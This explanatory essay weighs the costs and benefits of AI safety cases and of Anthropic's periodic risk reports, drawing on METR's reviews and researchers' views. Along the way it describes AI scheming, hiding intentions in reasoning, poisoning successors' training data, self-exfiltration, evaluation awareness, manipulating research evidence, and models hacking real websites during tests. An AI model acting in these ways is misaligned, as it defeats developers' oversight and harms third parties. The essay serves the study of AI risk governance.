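Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote one of the first proposals for AI safety cases, thinks that developers could already write comprehensive ones but that publishing them is more work than it is worth. He still values the thinking behind them. For example, working on safety cases made him take rare failures more seriously, because a model that turned hostile in one conversation might persuade other copies of itself to do the same. A developer could get this benefit from a rough internal document, but publishing it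 would also mean polishing it, removing trade secrets and answering critics.

Clymer would rather companies publish reports of the risks they observe than write safety cases. He thinks American policymakers associate safety cases with slow reviews of documents hundreds of pages long, and that a report leaves a company freer to go ahead. That freedom makes reports easier to get adopted, but it also means a company could report a serious risk and release the model anyway.

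Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic about what companies can show. In January 2025, he gave frontier companies less than a 20% chance of making a high-assurance safety case for AI that is better than the top human experts at almost everything, if such AI were built within four years. He means a thorough argument that the company is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, perhaps with a total risk below 0.25%.

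One obstacle is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt thought that even unusually favourable evidence, which he considered about 15% likely, would leave him with a 3% probability of scheming. To get the risk down to 0.25%, the company would have to reduce it a further twelvefold, perhaps by monitoring and restricting the model so closely that even a scheming one could do little damage. But he thought there was a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without becoming hopelessly uncompetitive.

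These figures are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Someone who started with a 0.5% probability of scheming would need only a factor of two. However, the company would also have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments, and Greenblatt doubted any company could do that in four years.

AI could do some of the safety work. Greenblatt thought that, on optimistic assumptions, it might add the equivalent of six years of research. About five of those years would come from models that speed up research tenfold, and the company would first need to show that those models weren't sabotaging the work.

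He didn't expect a company to pause until it could make the case, because the pause might last many years, and by then its competitors would have overtaken it. He also thought a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause alone, because it could use its models to reduce the risks that less careful companies create.

His other objection is that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will bias them, which is close to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. He would rather they looked for clear evidence of danger, and he is wary of tests that count towards a safety case if they go well but wouldn't change anybody's plans if they went badly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that a proper safety case should collect evidence about risks throughout development. But a developer in a hurry to release its model still has a reason to prefer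 reassuring evidence.

Buck Shlegeris, also an AI safety researcher, thinks his field spends too much time on measures that companies would adopt only if there were far more political will. He blames incentives. Staff at AI companies don't want to say how little delay their employers would accept, because admitting this would make the companies look reckless. People outside worry that if they discuss less demanding measures, companies will feel less pressure to adopt more demanding ones. He thinks safety cases therefore get more attention than they deserve.

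Safety cases might still be a good investment if every developer had to write one. Buhl and colleagues compare them with specific rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must run. It is often cheaper for companies to show that they have followed a rule, and their legal position is clearer. But a badly written rule can make them pay for useless tests, and rules for such a new technology are hard to write and may soon be out of date.

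Buhl and colleagues divide the extra cost of a safety case into risk management and documentation. A company that already manages its risks well should pay little extra for risk management, as with the shuttle's braking tests. They think safety cases suit frontier AI because it has only a few developers, who are relatively rich and know much more about their models than any regulator does. But the regulator has to pay for a new expert review of every case.

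Anthropic supports something similar for the industry as a whole. It recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, while trying to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. This would largely solve the problem of competitors who don't make safety cases, but only if the rules applied to all the important ones.

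### What will Anthropic do if its competitors don't pay?

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels, regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued, much as Greenblatt does, that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

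The current version, from July 2026, sets out when Anthropic will delay. It defines a "highly capable" model roughly as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
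| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy for a similar cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments don't cover the situation that worries Greenblatt most, a close race in which at least one competitor has no good argument for safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

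The policy requires more paperwork if Anthropic goes ahead in a close race. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, and justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public. If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must explicitly approve the report. The extra work should make the decision easier to examine, and it is a much smaller burden than a long pause.

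### A practice run

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first attempt at a full argument, written early as practice to find out what problems would come up. Anthropic's policy at the time required such an "affirmative case" about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) only for models more capable than any it had.

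Bowman and Wagner wrote the report with Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky. Their colleagues Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote an independent one. The report covers sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considers nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's control.

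The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It is called a risk report because "safety case" might suggest a claim to meet a level of risk set in advance. A risk report can be easier to finish because it doesn't have to show that the risk is below any particular figure, but somebody still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic (2025) deliberately put completeness ahead of speed, and its report was already behind the company's newest models when it came out on 28 October 2025. The report concentrates on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when the authors started writing, and only briefly discusses newer models such as Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The authors completed the main draft on 20 August, and reviews and revisions took another ten weeks.

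Bowman and colleagues say the exercise led them to substantially revise their ideas about how a model might cause harm, and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. Some of these changes concern the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide its intentions, which would make the reasoning much less useful as evidence.

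METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument depended on. Anthropic first replied that its training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An assessor who had only read the draft would probably have missed this.

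An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than the difference suggests. METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion but still thought the report was overconfident in places. In particular, it wasn't convinced that Opus 4 would need to write down its reasoning to hide simple misaligned goals.

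The reviewers had limited ways to check what Anthropic told them. They wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist, but managed to reach only one. They also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing it had effectively used to train its newer models.

Neither Bowman and colleagues nor METR state how many hours the exercise took, and published figures for the staff time spent on any AI developer's safety case or risk report are hard to find. The names and dates show that at least six Anthropic employees took part and that review and revision lasted ten weeks, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that time they spent on it. The benefits are easier to see than the cost, which is unusual for a safety case.

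### When it is easier to write the report

Anthropic soon began writing sabotage reports before its policy required them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of research ability that would make an affirmative case compulsory. But ruling out that level was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than the company liked, so it had already promised to write a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

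A rule that requires a safety case only above some threshold is meant to save money. But if a developer has to do a lot of work to show that a model is below the threshold, it loses much of that saving and may as well write the safety case.

METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was particularly concerned that evaluation awareness might have made the model look better in Anthropic's tests. METR also said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

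That is reasonable evidence, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model. If reviewers rely on it, the public is doing some of the testing. The shuttle's operator would have the same problem if the best evidence that the brakes worked were a month of carrying passengers without a collision.

### A survey of 16 people

METR was more critical of Anthropic's first general risk report, also from February 2026. It examined the section on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, which could dangerously speed up progress in AI or weapons. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk was very low, but finds the report's evidence inadequate to show this.

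Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it even if they thought the chance was 40%.

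Five people initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that such conversations could push people towards reassuring answers. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, although Anthropic had written that no participant thought the model met it.

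METR expected Anthropic to correct that statement, and dropped one significant and one minor issue when it updated its review. It also recommended a larger survey, more neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%. These changes would take very little work, so the effort involved doesn't seem to be a good excuse for the survey's weaknesses. Better evidence, such as an experiment measuring how much faster researchers work with the model, would take much more.

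METR began its review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. By then, Anthropic had published a separate report on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's review didn't cover.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, though it didn't use it or remove anything. METR wants to limit this right to removing sensitive information. An assessor is less useful to everyone else if the developer can block its findings, even if the developer never does.

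### Reports every three to six months

The February 2026 policy replaced the affirmative case with risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months instead of for each new model. Each report covers the models available to the public and some that only staff can use. It describes the threats, evidence and safeguards, assesses the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it.

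Anthropic's original policy called for a comprehensive round of capability tests every three months. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to focus on running tests often instead of improving them. One round had finished three days late because staff were still improving it.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis outside the new schedule if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

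Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, shows that even these shorter updates need upkeep. Anthropic published it on 7 April and corrected it three days later. One correction clarified that staff had tried to defeat only one key component of the monitoring system.

Whether periodic reports save time depends on how often they come out. Suppose a developer releases eight models a year, and a separate safety case for each takes 1,000 hours. A periodic report is broader, so it takes 2,000 hours, and the developer also writes two updates of 400 hours each:

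| Arrangement | Hours per year |
|---|---|
| A safety case for each of eight models | 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 |
| A report every six months, plus two updates | 2 × 2,000 + 2 × 400 = 4,800 |
| A report every three months, plus two updates | 4 × 2,000 + 2 × 400 = 8,800 |

With these invented figures, the developer saves 40% by reporting every six months but spends 10% more if it reports every three.

Periodic reports may also be better at finding risks, because some of the most worrying uses of a model take place inside the company before the public sees it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tried out an assessment of such uses at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

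Google DeepMind's safety framework also includes safety cases. The company has to write them for models that reach particular levels of dangerous capability, so the number depends on how many of its models reach those levels. As with Anthropic, the cost of the work is hard to find out.

### What do 186 pages buy?

Anthropic published its next periodic report on 14 August 2026. It ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). At three minutes a page, one person would need more than nine hours to read it. The policy requires Anthropic to share the full version with at least 200 employees. Most of them presumably won't read every page, but if all 200 did, it would take about 1,860 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

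Some of what Anthropic disclosed was serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

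Outsiders clearly learned something important from this. The reports may not have made anyone safer, though, because staff might have found the gap another way and mentioned it in the reports afterwards. The gap was also still open in February, when Anthropic published its first periodic report, so writing a long report about risks didn't by itself get the filters switched on.

The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to. He found nearly all of the 186 pages meaningfully new. He was less convinced by some of the arguments. For example, Anthropic relied partly on noticing if its models misbehaved, but it had failed for some time to notice that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, the models hacked real websites.

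The August report covered events up to 15 July. The policy allows a gap of up to 30 days so that authors don't have to keep rewriting the report as things change. This is a sensible way to save effort, though thezvi thought a month had become quite a long time in AI.

Anthropic can save more by skipping external review. Its policy requires a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge its conclusions properly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one, but thezvi notes that it didn't for the August report. Skipping external review seems unwise, given what METR found by asking follow-up questions about the pilot.

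When Anthropic commissions a full review, it asks for the results within 30 days. METR took longer for both the pilot and the survey. A faster review would be more useful to whoever decides about the next model, but would leave less time for the kind of questions that exposed the training problem.

### Doing the work once

Anthropic's policy lets it analyse similar models together if it explains why they belong together. Anthropic had already tried this in the pilot by describing which later models the conclusions would apply to. METR agreed that they applied to Opus 4.1, partly because of confidential details about how it differed from Opus 4.

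Reusing an earlier model's safety argument can save a great deal of work, but someone has to show that the models are similar in the ways that matter. The operator who moved an identical shuttle to a steep hill wrongly assumed that the old argument still applied. Two models might have almost the same test scores even though only one of them learned during training to hide its reasoning.

Buhl and colleagues describe another way to make a case last longer. The developer assumes that the model will become somewhat more capable as people find better ways to use it, argues that it would still be safe, and writes a new case only when the model has used up that margin. Suppose danger begins at 70 points on some test, the developer wants to stay below 60, and a model that scores 40 gains 2 points a month. The case lasts (60 − 40) / 2 = 10 months. If the next model starts at 56 and improves at the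 same rate, its case lasts only 2 months. The margin therefore saves the least work for the most capable models, which need the most careful cases.

Templates are supposed to reduce the work of writing a safety case's argument. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has built several, including one for arguing that a model can't provide dangerous help with cyberattacks. As with the shuttle's patterns, a developer that uses one still has to run its own tests and decide whether the argument suits its model.

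Developers that copy a template also copy its mistakes. Feakins and colleagues object that the cyberattack template offers evidence for one claim, that the system poses no risk of a new kind of attack, but no argument for why the evidence supports it. Kelly made the same complaint about older safety cases.

Lee and colleagues propose a more general set of templates. Someone writing a safety case chooses from several types of claim, argument and evidence, and combines them using four patterns for common problems with AI. One pattern deals with models that keep changing. Another compares a new system with whatever people used before, which helps when there are no reliable answers to check the system's output against.

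The paper illustrates its approach with an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. That system has a much narrower job than a frontier model, so even a large saving there might not carry over to frontier models. The paper's stated aim is to make safety cases more credible and adaptable, and it doesn't claim to have measured how many hours developers would save.

They also build on dynamic safety cases, which Cârlan and colleagues proposed for frontier AI in 2024. A dynamic safety case connects claims to measurements that computers update automatically. One claim might be that a monitoring system catches at least 95% of serious misbehaviour. If a weekly test finds that it catches only 90%, the software marks that claim and any that depend on it as doubtful, so engineers know which part of the case to look at. An agile safety case also changes in small steps, but people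 usually decide during their regular meetings what to update.

A dynamic safety case could have caught the missing biological weapons filters very early. A daily count of the chats going through the filters would have shown that some chats were missed. But someone would have had to think of doing that count, and they could then have done it without a safety case.

False alarms would use up some of the savings. If a case depends on 200 measurements, and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given week, engineers will have to investigate an average of two a week. At four hours each, that comes to 2 × 52 × 4 = 416 hours a year.

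Clymer has suggested saving human effort by having researchers carefully check one AI system, then trust it with certain tasks, including developing a more capable successor. Each successor would vouch for the next, so people wouldn't have to understand every system in detail. The danger is that mistakes accumulate. If each step has an independent 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten steps are sound is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

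According to Anthropic's policy, when AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the company has to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Checking for that could take up a lot of the time that AI has saved.

### Are AI developers leaving out the useful parts?

Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and general idea of safety cases but not enough of the method. One of the three, Habli, also helped write the warning that safety cases face a crisis of legitimacy, so he is not an uncritical supporter. But York researchers helped develop the method and may want others to use it.

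Their main complaint is that AI safety cases focus on whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety case for an AI model should likewise explain what its developers did before and during training to prevent harm, and what they will do from the model's release until they withdraw it.

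The timing of a safety case affects its cost because some precautions are available only early on. A developer worried that a model will provide too much information about biological weapons can remove some of the relevant material before training. Someone who begins the safety case after training can recommend adding filters to the finished model or training it again, which could be extremely expensive.

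Feakins and colleagues also want developers to use ordinary safety engineering tools, including hazard logs and formal risk assessments. They fear that without these tools, AI safety cases will become "paper safety", the problem Haddon-Cave found with the Nimrod. Supporters often justify AI safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this success is weak evidence if AI developers leave out the methods those industries rely on.

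Some of the criticism seems a little unfair to Anthropic's recent practice, which includes monitoring models inside the company and reporting regularly on changes to its safeguards. The pilot also affected how Anthropic trains its models. However, the policy doesn't require a full argument from the start of each model's development.

Safety engineers often assess a risk by combining its probability with the severity of the harm, but this traditional method is hard to apply to human extinction. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of extinction could seem infinite, in which case even a tiny probability would justify any precaution, however expensive. They suggest using the British principle of reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable. But to judge when the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate, somebody still has to decide the most it is worth paying to avoid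 extinction.

AI developers could start with a hazard log, which would take little extra work because they already publish many of the test results and safeguard descriptions that would go into one. Much of the extra work would be giving each hazard an owner and keeping the list up to date. In an entry for biological weapons, a developer could have listed someone responsible for checking that the filters were running everywhere.
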